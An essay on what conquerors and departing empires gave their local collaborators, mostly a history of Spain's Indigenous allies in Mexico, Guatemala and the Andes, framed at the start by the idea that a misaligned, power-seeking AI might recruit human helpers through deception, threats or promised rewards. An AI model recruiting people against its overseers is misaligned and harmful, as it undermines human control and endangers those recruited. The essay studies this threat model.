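# What conquerors and departing empires gave their local allies, and what this suggests about an AI's promised rewards

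## Who counts as a conqueror's collaborator, and why is the promised reward at risk?

Conquerors, occupying armies and revolutionary parties have rarely won without local people who guided their columns, fought beside them, fed them or changed sides at a useful moment. In return they have usually offered land, office, protection from an old enemy, or exemption from tribute (the regular payment in goods, labour or money that a subject people owes its ruler). Anyone weighing such an offer from a side that looks likely to win will want to know what earlier helpers got, which varied enormously. In Kenya, as Scheipers recounts in *Irregular auxiliaries after 1945*, Africans who had fought for Britain against the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s often rose to powerful positions in the independent state. In Algeria, tens of thousands of Muslims who had sided with France lost their lives after the French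 left.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers expect that a misaligned AI seeking power would also want human collaborators, because people can rent property, house servers and do physical work for it. The Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* says AIs could recruit them through deception, threats or a sincere promise that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that when reviewers of a 2021 analysis estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

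### Collaborators, victors and patrons

A collaborator, in the neutral sense, is a person or group that helps an outside power or a rising party against others of its own country or region. The historian Ronald Robinson seems to have meant no insult by the word when he argued in the 1970s and 1980s that European empires depended on local help from their creation to their end. But French and German readers think at once of people who served the Nazi occupation, so Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, prefer "cooperation" for most such relationships. They keep "collaboration" for people who chose to serve an empire knowing that it would overturn the local order. This narrower definition is hard to use when comparing rewards, because it depends on what helpers knew and intended, which the sources often leave unclear.

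The victor is the side that wins and then decides what its helpers receive. A patron is an outside power that arms, pays or protects a local ally and may later make peace or leave. An auxiliary is a local soldier who serves alongside a foreign army, usually outside its regular ranks. Scheipers distinguishes auxiliaries from proxies, who receive only indirect support from a third party pursuing its own strategic interest.

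Many collaborators would have found the label baffling, because they thought they were fighting their own war with foreign help. When British diplomats first came to Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, in the late eighteenth century, the ruler's court regarded the British as possible clients or, at best, as auxiliaries. According to Bührer and colleagues, the ruler would cooperate only if the British supplied troops that he could use against his Indian rivals. Two centuries later, in the Dhofar rebellion in Oman, the sultan's side raised tribal units called *firqats*, every one of which mutinied at least once. Scheipers quotes a British brigadier's complaint that they operated "as their own interests dictate". Such a group may count a neighbour's defeat as a large part of its reward. It may also remember the arrangement as a treaty between equals, while its partner remembers hiring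 local fighters.

Members of the same group could also fare differently, so whether "the Bengalis" gained from working with Britain has no single answer. Bureaucrats and princes could prosper under an arrangement that ruined the farmers beneath them, and Bührer and colleagues observe that cooperation with some social classes often went on at the same time as brute force against others. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose forefathers had served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He also described how misgovernment and corruption by East India Company officials drained Bengal of wealth, at the expense of the local nobility, the official class and the mass of the people.

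### Three situations after the victory

What a collaborator can hope for depends heavily on what the winning side does next.

Sometimes the victor stays and rules, as Spain did in Mexico. But empires, as the historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper put it, "could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors". So the victor often turns to indirect rule, governing a conquered people through their own rulers and officials, and its collaborators keep some of their value after the fighting stops. They can lose that value later, as happened when colonial bureaucracies replaced chiefs and other traditional intermediaries, a change that Bührer and colleagues date to the late nineteenth century.

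In other wars the patron makes peace or goes home. It may bear its ally no ill will, but the ally's safety now depends on whoever holds the country next. Scheipers compared six insurgencies after 1945, in Indochina, Malaya, Kenya, Algeria, Vietnam and Dhofar. Britain gave up both Malaya and Kenya, but the auxiliaries there still fared well because the insurgents had lost the war and did not take over the state. Where insurgents did take over, the auxiliaries were in great danger, and their patrons had made them easy to find. Colonial governments recruited these militias mainly as a public display of loyalty and gave them little training or equipment. Malaya's Home Guard had 250,000 members by 1952, many with nothing better than a shotgun, and it was valuable because everyone could see whose side its members had taken.

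Members of a revolutionary coalition face a different danger, which comes from a former ally rather than a foreign ruler or a departing empire. After several parties or armies bring down a shared enemy, the strongest of them must live beside partners who have weapons, followers and claims of their own. It may see those partners as the most likely challengers for power.

### Why the promise weakens once the war is won

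All three situations share what political scientists call a commitment problem. A promise is hard to trust when the promiser will later be strong enough to break it without consequences. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the classic statement of this problem for relations between states. A settlement would save both sides the lives and money lost in fighting, so theorists have had to explain why bargaining ever fails. Most of this work has concentrated on two explanations, commitment problems and missing information, according to Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*.

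To illustrate the collaborator's problem, suppose an invader wants a port that yields 100 bars of silver a year. The road to it runs through a mountain valley whose people can block the pass or open it. The invader has a 25% chance of taking the port without their help and a 75% chance with it. He offers the valley 20 bars a year, forever, if it joins him. He is sincere when he makes the offer, because the valley's help raises his expected income by 50 bars a year, more than the 20 he would pay.

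The valley has to do its part first. It opens the pass, and 300 of its 1,000 fighting men die attacking the port. Once the port falls, the invader has its revenue, its walls and many new recruits, and he has already received all the help the valley had to offer. If he stops paying, the 700 surviving fighters can raid his caravans, which would cost him perhaps 5 bars a year, while keeping his word costs 20. He therefore has a reason to break it even if his character hasn't changed.

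Suppose instead that a rival kingdom is likely to attack the port within a few years, and that losing the pass then would cost the invader the equivalent of 30 bars a year. He pays, as he would if three other valleys held similar promises and would all revolt on hearing that he had cheated one of them. But he has reason to pay only while the danger lasts. Once he has built his own fort above the pass, or the rival kingdom has collapsed, the comparison is again 20 bars against 5.

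The valley's elders can work all this out beforehand. If they refuse to help, both sides lose a bargain that they would have preferred to none, so the invader may want a way to commit himself to paying. The elders may also help him knowing that he might not pay. If the port's present lords take 30 bars a year from the valley, getting rid of them could make it worth helping the invader even if his silver never arrives.

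The economist Roger Myerson turned this reasoning into a formal model. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagined an island that gives its ruler an income R. Challengers appear at random, at an average rate λ, and the ruler must defeat each one in battle with the help of captains. If he has n captains and his rival has m, he wins with probability

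p = n^s / (n^s + m^s),

where s measures how much an advantage in numbers counts. Fighting costs each captain c, and everyone discounts future income at a rate δ. A captain will therefore fight only for a promised income of at least c(δ + λ)/p, to be paid for as long as the leader stays in power.

Myerson's numerical example has R = 90, λ = 0.2 (a challenge every five years on average, if the unit of time is a year), δ = 0.05, c = 5 and s = 1.5. Competition for power then pushes each side towards 30 captains. Each captain has an even chance of winning and needs 2.5 a year, so the ruler's annual wage bill is 75 out of an income of 90. If he keeps paying it, the present value of his expected income after wages is 100. If he pays no one, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger overthrows him, which has a present value of 360. He gains by cheating even if every captain is certain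 to desert him at the next battle, because that battle is on average five years away. Captains who foresee this will not enlist.

In the model, a leader can make his promises credible through what Myerson calls a strong court, a forum where his supporters meet, learn at once if he has cheated any of them, and can bring him down immediately. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, while paying is worth 100, so he gains by giving his followers the means to depose him. If supporters can only withhold their help next time, the force that a leader can credibly promise to pay shrinks towards zero as challenges become rare.

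Myerson remarks that a leader's reputation protects only those whose mistreatment would alarm his other supporters. If his court regards a group as alien, he can cheat that group without losing the court's trust. An Indigenous ally of a European king or a minority militia paid by a distant republic could easily be in that position.

The model is a limited guide to history because it assumes that a ruler can govern between battles without the captains who put him in power. This is less true of a conqueror who needs local chiefs to collect his taxes. The model also assumes that supporters judge their prospects correctly. Myerson acknowledges that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin turned on their own courtiers, and treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters must have misjudged their leader. Even if he is right, the main risk for a person deciding whether to help a rising power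 is making the same misjudgement.

### How to judge what a collaborator received

To compare cases fairly, we need to know what the victor or patron promised, what it delivered within a few years, and what the helpers or their heirs still held about 25 or 30 years later. The last fact often changes whether the promise looks kept. For example, land granted in the year of victory may have passed to settlers by the time the recipients' children are adults.

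The promise can be the hardest of the three to establish. Much of the surviving record is European, and Bührer and colleagues warn that imperial agents liked to collect written statements of consent from local leaders and often used coercion to get them. Some helpers never had a specific promise, only expectations that their partners encouraged or at least did not correct.

Four outcomes cover most of the range.

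| Outcome | Within a few years | A generation later |
|---|---|---|
| Lastingly paid | The helpers receive most of what they were due | They or their heirs still hold most of it |
| Paid and then eroded | The helpers receive most of what they were due | They have lost much of it to taxes, settlers, officials or new laws |
| Abandoned | The victor or patron ends its pay or protection and leaves the helpers to face their enemies | Their condition depends on those enemies and on who gives them refuge |
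| Destroyed | The victor itself kills, imprisons or forcibly disbands them | They no longer exist as an organised group |

Abandonment and destruction differ in who does the harm, which is a poor guide to how many people die. An abandoned militia may be massacred, while the members of a destroyed party may go home after losing their leaders. One group can also fall under two headings at once, for instance when its nobles keep their estates but its commoners lose their exemption from tribute.

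These labels record only whether collaborators received a reward and whether it lasted, so they don't show whether helping was a mistake. That depends on what happened to neighbours who stayed neutral or fought back. A collaborator whose reward shrank over fifty years may still have done better than neighbours the conqueror attacked.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In Scheipers's six wars, the base rate for loyalist auxiliaries faring well depends on which wars are included. It is one half across all six, since they fared well in Malaya, Kenya and Dhofar and badly in Indochina, Algeria and Vietnam. But their side won the first three wars and lost the other three, so the rate is three out of three among wars won and zero out of three among wars lost. Recruits had to choose before they knew whether their side would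 win. Six is also a very small number of cases, and Scheipers picked these wars because historians had documented them well, leaving out others such as Brunei and Borneo.

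## What did Spain give the Tlaxcalans, and how much of it lasted?

The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico helped Spain defeat the Aztec empire. Spain ruled the country for three centuries after 1521, so they and their descendants had a long time to claim what they thought it owed them. They lived just east of the Valley of Mexico and spoke Nahuatl, like the Mexica of Tenochtitlan who led the empire. Fargher, Blanton and Heredia Espinoza point out that the empire entirely surrounded them, yet it had still failed to absorb them when the Spaniards landed.

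### From enemies to allies

When Hernán Cortés entered the province of Tlaxcala in 1519, its warriors fought several bloody battles to keep the Spaniards out. In his 1953 lecture *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, the historian Charles Gibson stressed that the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés only after losing. Xicotencatl, their captain general, came to the Spanish camp with about fifty leading men. According to Cortés's second letter to the emperor Charles V, included in Fitch's (2004) source collection *The Conquest of Mexico*, they asked to enter the emperor's service and begged pardon for their "past errors".

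Tlaxcalans then took part in the massacre at Cholula, and they sheltered the Spaniards who survived the flight from Tenochtitlan in 1520. Both sides were now offering rewards to win allies. Cortés reported that the Mexica were offering a year without tribute to peoples who would kill or expel the Spaniards. Tlaxcalans later said that Mexica envoys had come to Tlaxcala itself and offered half the empire.

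The Tlaxcalans stayed with Cortés. Their porters carried the parts of thirteen ships to the lake around Tenochtitlan, and their soldiers made up much of the army that took the city in 1521. Guzmán Ortiz (2021), in *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala*, follows the historian Matthew Restall in estimating that Spaniards made up no more than 1% of the attackers. Huejotzingo, Chalco and other towns had joined Cortés in much the same way, and Gibson thought Tlaxcala probably differed only in the number of men it sent.

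### What had Cortés promised?

If Cortés made the Tlaxcalans a large offer, he probably made it in 1520, when he returned to their province with a defeated force and needed a new army. No written record of such an offer survives from that time. In 1562 the province's council told Philip II that Cortés had promised Tlaxcala, in the Crown's name, four more towns and freedom from tribute. *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* (Díaz Serrano, 2012) calls this an ingenious argument. The Tlaxcalans lacked the written proofs of service that Spanish officials expected, but Castilians took a man's word very seriously and expected their king to keep his.

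Accounts of the terms kept changing. In a 1561 letter, the council said that the Crown itself had already freed Tlaxcala from tribute, and did not mention Cortés. By 1565 it was saying that Cortés had also offered the city of Cholula, a share of everything he conquered, and command of a fortress in Mexico City. In the *Informe*, a petition that Guzmán Ortiz dates to the 1680s, the old lords ask Cortés only to leave them as free as he found them.

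Neither Cortés nor the soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who wrote a history of the campaign, mentions such a bargain. Both had a reason to leave it out, since mentioning it would have shown how badly the Spaniards needed help. In 1565 the council arranged for officials to question 17 Spanish veterans. But the council wrote the 24 questions itself, and one of them stated the promise for the witness to confirm.

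Royal decrees from 1575 onwards also repeat the promise, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because clerks based such decrees on what petitioners told them. In a decree of 1590, the king introduces the story with the words "it has been reported to me". Gibson even called royal documents the least trustworthy in the history of Spanish colonisation.

The best early evidence is a letter that Cortés wrote to Charles V in October 1524, three years after the siege. He said he had kept Tlaxcala for the Crown, instead of assigning it to a settler, because its people had done so much of the conquering and "so that they may seem to have somewhat more freedom". He did not mention the tribute they were already paying.

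Cortés very likely promised the Tlaxcalans something, but it is much more doubtful that he promised perpetual freedom from tribute, partly because of when the claim appeared. According to Díaz Serrano, Tlaxcala's nobles had tolerated tribute while they controlled its collection and could run it to their own advantage. In 1552 the Crown ordered royal officials to take over the collection. It then prepared to tax people individually, which would have put many lesser nobles on the same list as commoners.

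### What the Crown granted

Five Tlaxcalan nobles lived in Spain between 1527 and 1530. They asked the empress Isabel for favours, and she wrote to the high court in Mexico City to find out who they were and what they had done, but they went home with nothing. Meanwhile, Franciscan friars in Tlaxcala had begun a violent campaign against the old religion. Several native priests and nobles died in it, including some who had fought beside the Spaniards a few years earlier.

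A second delegation, led by the province's governor, Diego Maxixcatzin, did much better. In 1535 Charles V gave Tlaxcala a coat of arms and the title of loyal city, and he guaranteed that it would always belong to the Crown. The guarantee mattered more than the title, because elsewhere the Crown was assigning whole communities to private Spaniards under the *encomienda*, which gave the holder a right to their tribute or labour. Charles renewed his guarantee in 1541. In 1545 the Tlaxcalan lords and a royal judge drew up rules for a town council, or *cabildo*, in which the four hereditary lords sat beside elected Tlaxcalan officials.

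The delegation of 1562 asked for exemption from tribute. In 1563 Philip II confirmed the earlier grants, fixed the province's boundaries, raised the city's title to "very noble and very loyal" and gave coats of arms to eight nobles. Those eight and their lineages became exempt from tribute, but everyone else continued to pay it.

Four more envoys reached Spain in the 1580s with Diego Muñoz Camargo, who served as their interpreter and presented Philip II with an illustrated history of Tlaxcala. They watched the nobles of Castile swear allegiance to the king's heir and won new coats of arms and a further title. Philip also confirmed that Tlaxcalans did not have to do labour service in the neighbouring Spanish city of Puebla. On 20 May 1585 he freed the whole population from tribute.

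### How to petition a king

The Tlaxcalans had to ask for nearly all of this. Petitions worked best in person, but a viceroy could refuse permission to travel, and one apparently did so in 1552. The council then gave its case to a Franciscan bound for Spain, along with gold to cover the cost of obtaining a decree. For the journey of 1562, it borrowed 400 pesos from the province's nobles, enough for a stay of ten months. The Crown took ten years to respond to the testimony of 1565, and then asked for more information, which the council sent in 1576. A judge in Mexico City advised against exempting the Tlaxcalans from tribute because their province was fertile and populous, though he thought such loyal friends deserved other favours.

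In June 1552 the council decided to send a delegation to the emperor with a painted record of Cortés's arrival and the wars that followed, and to pay for the journey with a special tax on all Tlaxcalans. This is the first known mention of the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a painted cloth. Its central scene shows the province's place under the Spanish monarchy, and the scenes around it show the battles in which Tlaxcalans fought alongside Spaniards. The delegation never sailed. Díaz Serrano concludes that no king could have received the Lienzo before 1562, though historians used to believe that envoys had delivered it to the court around 1550.

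Gibson noticed that the Lienzo and other documents meant for the king leave out the battles of 1519. The council's minutes for November 1562 contain the approved version, in which the old lords received the Spaniards with love and not with war. In a 1703 petition, the council argued that tribute was the mark of a conquered people, so the Tlaxcalans, as conquerors, should not have to pay it. Tlaxcala could hardly make that argument if it admitted that it had fought Cortés and lost.

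The omission seems to have worked, since a royal document of 1585 repeats that the Tlaxcalans had welcomed the Spaniards without being forced to. The court could have known better, because Cortés had told Charles V in the letter of 1524 that he first had to conquer the Tlaxcalans, and that this had taken a good deal of trouble.

### What the grants were worth in practice

Tlaxcala owed the Crown 8,000 *fanegas* of maize a year (about a bushel and a half each). Since 1575 this payment had been called *reconocimiento*, or acknowledgement, instead of tribute. When Philip abolished Tlaxcala's tribute in 1585, treasury officials ordered the reconocimiento to continue. Gibson found that Tlaxcalans had paid year after year from 1521 and that the exemption was never carried out. The exemption from labour outside the province also failed, and Tlaxcalans worked in the Atlixco valley and on Puebla's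 cathedral. Gibson judged many of the other privileges to be merely honorary.

In 1590 the king promised not to raise the payment for thirty years. Three years later a viceroy added a new tax of 8,000 pesos a year. The council agreed to pay it for two years, but officials kept collecting it afterwards. Officials had based the sum on 16,000 taxpayers paying half a peso each. But epidemics were killing people throughout the region, including Tlaxcalans, and about six years later the council said that fewer than 7,000 taxpayers remained. If so, each remaining taxpayer's share had more than doubled. The council had an incentive to give a low figure, and an official count finished in 1628 listed 12,060, though Guzmán Ortiz thinks the official counts were too high.

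The province also lost land. Spaniards had founded Puebla nearby in the early 1530s, and their livestock trampled Tlaxcalan crops. The Crown regulated cattle ranches in the province in 1550 and 1551, with little effect, and land grants to Spaniards multiplied despite royal decrees. Some Tlaxcalans had little choice but to sell land to Spaniards in hard times, a fact the council avoided mentioning when it complained in 1562. By the 1580s, the council had stopped asking the king to remove all Spanish estates and wanted him to remove only those it had not licensed.

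By 1600 the council could no longer pay its debts. Between 1597 and 1608 the authorities jailed 27 Tlaxcalan nobles and seized officials' property to cover what the province owed, which had reached 21,599 pesos. According to Gibson, the jailings stopped all government business for many months. From 1599 the viceroy chose the governor. Early in the seventeenth century the governors were men of mixed descent, and many were not from Tlaxcala.

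The council kept petitioning. In 1624 it cited Cortés's promise again but got no reduction. In 1681 the Crown wrote seven of Tlaxcala's privileges into its general code for the Americas. One allowed only natives of the province to govern it, and another barred viceroys from stopping its people from writing to the king. The petition of 1703 shows that Tlaxcalans were still paying both the maize and the tax added in 1593. The Newberry Library's *Concessions and privileges granted to the Tlaxcalan Indians by the Spanish monarchs*, a manuscript dated 1732 to 1808, comes from the same effort to preserve the province's status.

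Tlaxcala outlived the Spanish empire and is now a state of Mexico. The 1535 guarantee and the border Tlaxcala agreed with Puebla in 1543 probably helped keep it intact, though it is hard to say how much.

### Nobles and commoners

On tribute and labour, Gibson's low opinion of the privileges is hard to dispute. Historians who see more value in the alliance usually point to self-government. Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, argues that Tlaxcala's leaders kept their autonomy up to 1558 by choosing carefully which colonial authority to appeal to. Guzmán Ortiz takes a later example from the historian Andrea Martínez Baracs. In 1564 a royal inspector wanted to make the nobles' tenants direct taxpayers of the king, with land of their own and no rent to pay, which the tenants might have preferred. Tlaxcalan envoys who happened to be at court prevented this, so the province's lords kept control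 of land and labour.

Gibson accepted that the council of about 1550 was vigorous and protected the province against Spanish intrusion. He even had the impression that Tlaxcala's nobles sometimes exploited the Spaniards. But the alliance doesn't explain all of this. Lockhart, in *Complex Municipalities*, observes that Indigenous states across central Mexico kept a recognisable form through the sixteenth century, and in many cases to the end of Spanish rule. Tlaxcala's clearest advantages over other Indigenous states were its protection from the encomienda and the hearing its envoys could get in Spain.

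Nobles took most of the benefit. When the envoys of 1562 came home with their decrees, the council rewarded them by having commoners build their houses. In 1589 a group of nobles and commoners accused the governor and council of collecting illegal taxes. That year, Philip II wrote that Tlaxcala's own officials were hiring out more than 600 people a week to work outside the province. The workers received no pay, and many fell ill and died. Tlaxcala's envoys had spent years asking the Crown to protect Tlaxcalans from this kind of work.

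By 1670 many commoners trusted the viceroy's officials more than they trusted their own lords. When the officials brought in a new tax count that bypassed the council, commoners treated it as a victory, although their payments later went up.

Around 1550, a generation after the conquest, the nobles still held most of what the Crown had granted them by then. They lost much of it over the next fifty years, so they belong with the collaborators whom a victor rewarded but whose reward eroded. Some families kept a useful rank for much longer. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen*, a study of the Salazar family, describes a man named don José who had to prove good lineage to get a licence, and who hired a scribe to search Tlaxcala's register of nobles and confirm his descent from an Indigenous lord. Commoners gained less from the start. They had Tlaxcalan lords over them instead of a Spanish encomienda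 holder, but they never stopped paying tribute.

### The settlers who went north

Tlaxcalans who left home got more durable rewards. The Crown wanted loyal farmers and soldiers on its northern frontier, where it was at war with nomadic peoples the Spaniards called Chichimecs. In 1560 Tlaxcala's council refused a viceroy's request for settlers. By about 1590, Philip II had just rebuked the council over the accusations of misrule and it needed to prove its usefulness, so it agreed to send 400 families.

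A charter of 14 March 1591 extended Tlaxcala's privileges to the new colonies. McEnroe, in *From Colony to Nationhood in Mexico*, writes that it also guaranteed the rank of *hidalgo*, the lowest grade of Spanish nobility, to the founding families and all their descendants. The defining advantage of noble rank was freedom from tribute, so these settlers formally received what the home province had spent thirty years requesting. Tlaxcala itself got very little in return for losing hundreds of people. Tlaxcalans who had settled in Guatemala after fighting there had to press their own claims.

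The northern settlers' rank still had some value in 1782. In San Miguel de Aguayo, a Tlaxcalan colony in Nuevo León, the local magistrate, Marcos Suarez, had a stonemason named Antonio Gonzales jailed and whipped for adultery. Gonzales appealed to the provincial governor, arguing that he was a Tlaxcalan noble and that no magistrate could whip a noble like a commoner. The town council investigated his ancestry, cast doubt on it, and added that even nobles could be whipped for some offences.

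Nobody in the case questioned whether Tlaxcalan nobility existed or carried legal privileges. One reason may be that the colonies were still doing the work the Crown had created them to do. Gonzales was a sergeant in the town militia and said he had served in the frontier forces, whereas the home province was relying on what its ancestors had done in 1521. The people who applied the law also had a stake in it. Suarez, who had ordered the whipping, claimed Tlaxcalan noble rank himself.

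## Did Spain's other Indigenous allies get what they asked for?

Most other peoples who had fought for the Spaniards lacked Tlaxcala's protection from the encomienda and its access to the court. But they could use the same legal procedure as Spanish conquistadors to claim rewards, and one group in Guatemala pursued its case for more than half a century.

### The sworn file of services

A *probanza* was a file of sworn testimony about a petitioner's services, which he submitted to the Crown to request a reward. The petitioner wrote the questions his witnesses would answer, as Tlaxcala's council did in 1565, and then added copies of any royal decrees that helped his case.

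Moreno Yánez and Oberem (1981), in *Contribución a la etnohistoria ecuatoriana*, observe that the Spanish conquerors of the Inca empire seldom mentioned their Indigenous allies, because they needed to play up their own exploits if they wanted favours from the king. An official in Spain who read only the conquerors' own files would have had little idea that the Crown owed the allies anything.

The form of a petition also mattered. Most Indigenous petitioners in the valley of Guatemala wrote to the Crown as humble subjects in need. The leaders of Ciudad Vieja, a colony of Indigenous veterans, instead listed their battles, as the conquistadors did in their own petitions. Matthew (2015), in *«Por ser valientes»*, thinks they did so to stress that they were conquerors themselves. This form let them present a reward as something the king owed them for their service, rather than as an act of mercy.

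### The veterans of Ciudad Vieja

Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's lieutenants, invaded Guatemala in 1524, and his brother Jorge led a second invasion in 1527. Most of their soldiers were Nahuas (Nahuatl speakers from central Mexico) or people from Oaxaca, further south. Bernal Díaz counted only 300 allies leaving Mexico City with Pedro. But a Tlaxcalan veteran testified that two or three thousand people had marched on from Tehuantepec, and a Spanish veteran spoke of about 7,000, though he may have been combining several campaigns. Matthew thinks Díaz could be right about how many left Mexico City, because many more joined along the road.

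Many of these soldiers settled in Guatemala. Restall (2010), in *Perspectivas indígenas de la conquista de Guatemala*, quotes a letter that some of them, Tlaxcalan and Mexica veterans, sent to the king in 1547. They wrote that the Alvarado brothers had banished them from their homelands, that Spanish captains had hanged and killed many of them, and that they had been forced to hand over more than 400 slaves as tribute. The Spaniards had promised them their own Maya tributaries, the reward a Spanish conquistador would have hoped for. Instead, the veterans said, the Spaniards had divided them up among themselves as if they were slaves.

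The veterans already had some protection on paper. The empress Isabel had exempted Indigenous conquerors from the encomienda in 1532, and the Crown had confirmed this in 1543. In January 1564 two leaders of Ciudad Vieja, don Francisco de Oñate and don Juan de Tapia, included both decrees in a probanza asking for freedom from tribute. Oñate, a Tlaxcalan noble, had complained to the king years earlier that he had lost his inheritance at home while looking after Spanish interests in Guatemala. The file is now in an archive in Seville as Justicia 291.

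Twenty-two Spaniards and seven Nahuas testified, in towns from southern Mexico to Honduras. Some of the Spaniards had invaded Guatemala with the Alvarados, and at least two held encomiendas and had sat on the town council of Santiago, the Spanish capital. The Spaniards' evidence deserves some weight, since they had no obvious reason to want other people excused from tribute. They kept mentioning allies whom Oñate and Tapia had left out, including Mixtecs, Zapotecs and Maya. By the end of 1564 the petitioners were trying to speak for all the Indigenous conquerors who had come from Mexico, and for some Maya groups.

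The governor sent the file to Spain in January 1565 and ordered the veterans to pay tribute like everyone else until the Crown decided. A delegation went to Mexico City in 1566 to protest. In February 1571 the Council of the Indies, which governed Spain's American territories for the king, rejected the claim. The veterans appealed and won permission to compile a second probanza, which they finished in 1573.

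The first file had been mainly about what the veterans did in the war. The questions of 1573 were about their status: whether they had all been warriors and noble lords, whether they had paid tribute before they became Christians, and whether the laws of Castile freed nobles and conquerors from tribute, as their own laws had. Four elderly Nahua veterans testified, as did Francisco de la Cueva, a former governor of Guatemala who had married Pedro de Alvarado's half-Tlaxcalan daughter.

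After their claim on behalf of nearly everyone failed, Ciudad Vieja's leaders argued that they had little in common with the people around them. The Maya allies no longer appeared in the case, and a witness from Cholula said the Indigenous conquerors were more capable than the other Indians of the country. Matthew finds the questions insistent and at times desperate, and suspects that the veterans felt betrayed.

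The Crown gave way in 1622 and exempted the people of Ciudad Vieja from some of the tribute that the local Maya owed. Fifty-eight years had passed since Oñate and Tapia opened the case, and almost a century since the invasion, so the exemption went to the veterans' descendants.

The allies' descendants in Guatemala, known there as Mexicanos, seem to have received a large portion of what was asked for. *El náhuatl y la identidad mexicana en la Guatemala colonial* (Matthew, 2000) reports that they were exempt from most of the tribute that other Indigenous people there paid. They were also exempt from some compulsory labour and had the right to march as a militia in the parade of the royal banner. Richardson (2013), in a review of Matthew's book *Memories of Conquest*, adds that the lower tribute rate depended on proving Mexicano descent. Families therefore had a financial reason to care whom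 their children married.

### Three towns in central Mexico

The council of Huejotzingo wrote its *Letter to the King of Spain* to Philip II in 1560, after royal officials raised the town's money tribute from 2,050 pesos to 14,800. The town's leaders recalled that they had fed the Spaniards, carried their wounded and supplied wood and pitch for the boats that attacked Tenochtitlan. They compared themselves favourably with the Tlaxcalans, who had fought Cortés for fifteen days and, they said, often ran away in later battles. Cortés had told them many times that he would speak to the king for them. "But perhaps before you he forgot us," they wrote. They could not afford to send anyone to Spain, and the appeal failed.

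An earlier appeal had gone much better. Wired Humanities' *Plate 1, tributes* describes a painted record of the goods that Huejotzingo had to supply. The petitioners asked for relief because they had helped Cortés, and won a 66% reduction. The anthropologist Mysyk believes such appeals to past service were losing their force by mid-century. One likely reason is that by then Spain needed Huejotzingo's soldiers much less, and no rival power in central Mexico could have recruited them.

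The lords of Xochimilco, in the Valley of Mexico, petitioned the king in 1563, saying they had sent 2,500 warriors to Honduras and Guatemala with Pedro de Alvarado, their encomienda holder. They wrote that the Spaniards were few, badly supplied and ignorant of the roads, and that "a thousand times we saved them from death". Huejotzingo's council had recently told the king that only its own people had gone on these campaigns.

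The lords of Quauhquechollan, south-east of Mexico City, seem to have bargained before they fought. Their town belonged to Jorge de Alvarado's encomienda, so they had to send him soldiers. But Restall thinks they also negotiated privileges and exemptions in return for the large force they contributed in 1527. In 1535 and again in 1545, while the conquest was still recent, they asked the authorities to protect their land. Mysyk judges their efforts relatively successful. The town received a land grant in 1545 and another in 1595, made up of one pasture and seven *caballerías*, the standard unit for grants of farmland.

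By 1613 the town's council said it couldn't afford livestock for the pasture and asked permission to plough it. Twenty-three Spaniards in the area paid the Crown in 1643 to legalise their hold on 124.5 caballerías of land, some of it well inside the town's boundaries. Even a fairly successful ally ended up with much less land than the settlers who came after the war.

### The Kaqchikel

The Kaqchikel Maya had their own kingdom in the Guatemalan highlands and were long-standing rivals of the neighbouring K'iche'. When Alvarado attacked the K'iche' in 1524, the Kaqchikel sent him warriors at his request. According to the Kaqchikel chronicle, he then asked their lords who their other enemies were. They named the Tz'utujil, and five days later he marched against them.

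The Kaqchikel saw two rivals defeated within months of joining the Spaniards, but the alliance also broke down within months. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Ovando 2024) describes how the Kaqchikel then delayed the Spanish conquest for several years. They lost, and Spain imposed a heavy tribute on them. One noble family, the Xajil, kept some of its rank and wrote the Kaqchikel chronicle.

Some Kaqchikel lived in Ciudad Vieja, next to the Mexican veterans. In 1572 they wrote to the king in Nahuatl, in a fairly humble tone. Four years later they wrote again, this time in Spanish, and argued much more proudly that they too had helped in the conquest and deserved favours. Matthew suggests that they borrowed this language from the lawsuit of their Mexican neighbours, who had dropped the Maya from it three years before.

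### The Cañari and the Huanca

The Cañari of southern Ecuador had more urgent reasons for joining the Spaniards. They had backed the losing side in the Inca civil war, and the winner, Atahualpa, had massacred them for it. A Spanish chronicler reported that in 1547 the Cañari still had fifteen women for every man. In 1532 several of their leaders met Francisco Pizarro on the coast at Túmbez and asked for help against Atahualpa's officials. They followed him to Cajamarca, watched the Spaniards capture Atahualpa, and then guided and fought for the force that conquered Quito.

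The Cañari got their revenge quickly, but protection was harder to get. By 1536 at least some of them had a Spanish encomienda holder, who led Cañari soldiers to Lima when an Inca army besieged it. In January 1540 another Spaniard, Pedro de Vergara, arrived to prepare an expedition, seized their food and rounded up 800 of them as porters. Their lords complained to the town council of Quito, which called their province the key to the country and sent an official to deal with him. Vergara left, but Moreno Yánez and Oberem think he may have done so because he was summoned to fight in a civil war among the Spaniards.

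Some Cañari leaders gained more. The Spaniards made Diego Vilchumlay, who had been at Túmbez, the *cacique* (Indigenous lord) of a group of communities, and the office stayed in his family. But when one of his sons wanted to pass it to a brother in 1594, the brother had to submit a file proving what their father had done more than sixty years earlier. Schoepflin also found that don Pedro Purqui, a Cañari lord in Cuzco, the old Inca capital, joined four Inca leaders in a declaration for a friar's history in 1590, so he evidently still had some standing there.

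The Huanca, who lived around Jauja in the Peruvian highlands, recorded the help they gave the Spanish on khipus, the knotted cords that Andean people used for accounts. Khipu Field Guide's *Khipu Recitation* lists 4,755 *fanegas* of maize for Pizarro's journey to Cuzco and 515 men who fought beside a small Spanish garrison, 79 of whom died. These figures are good evidence of what the Huanca believed Spain owed them, but they don't show what Spain paid.

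### How far to trust the petitions

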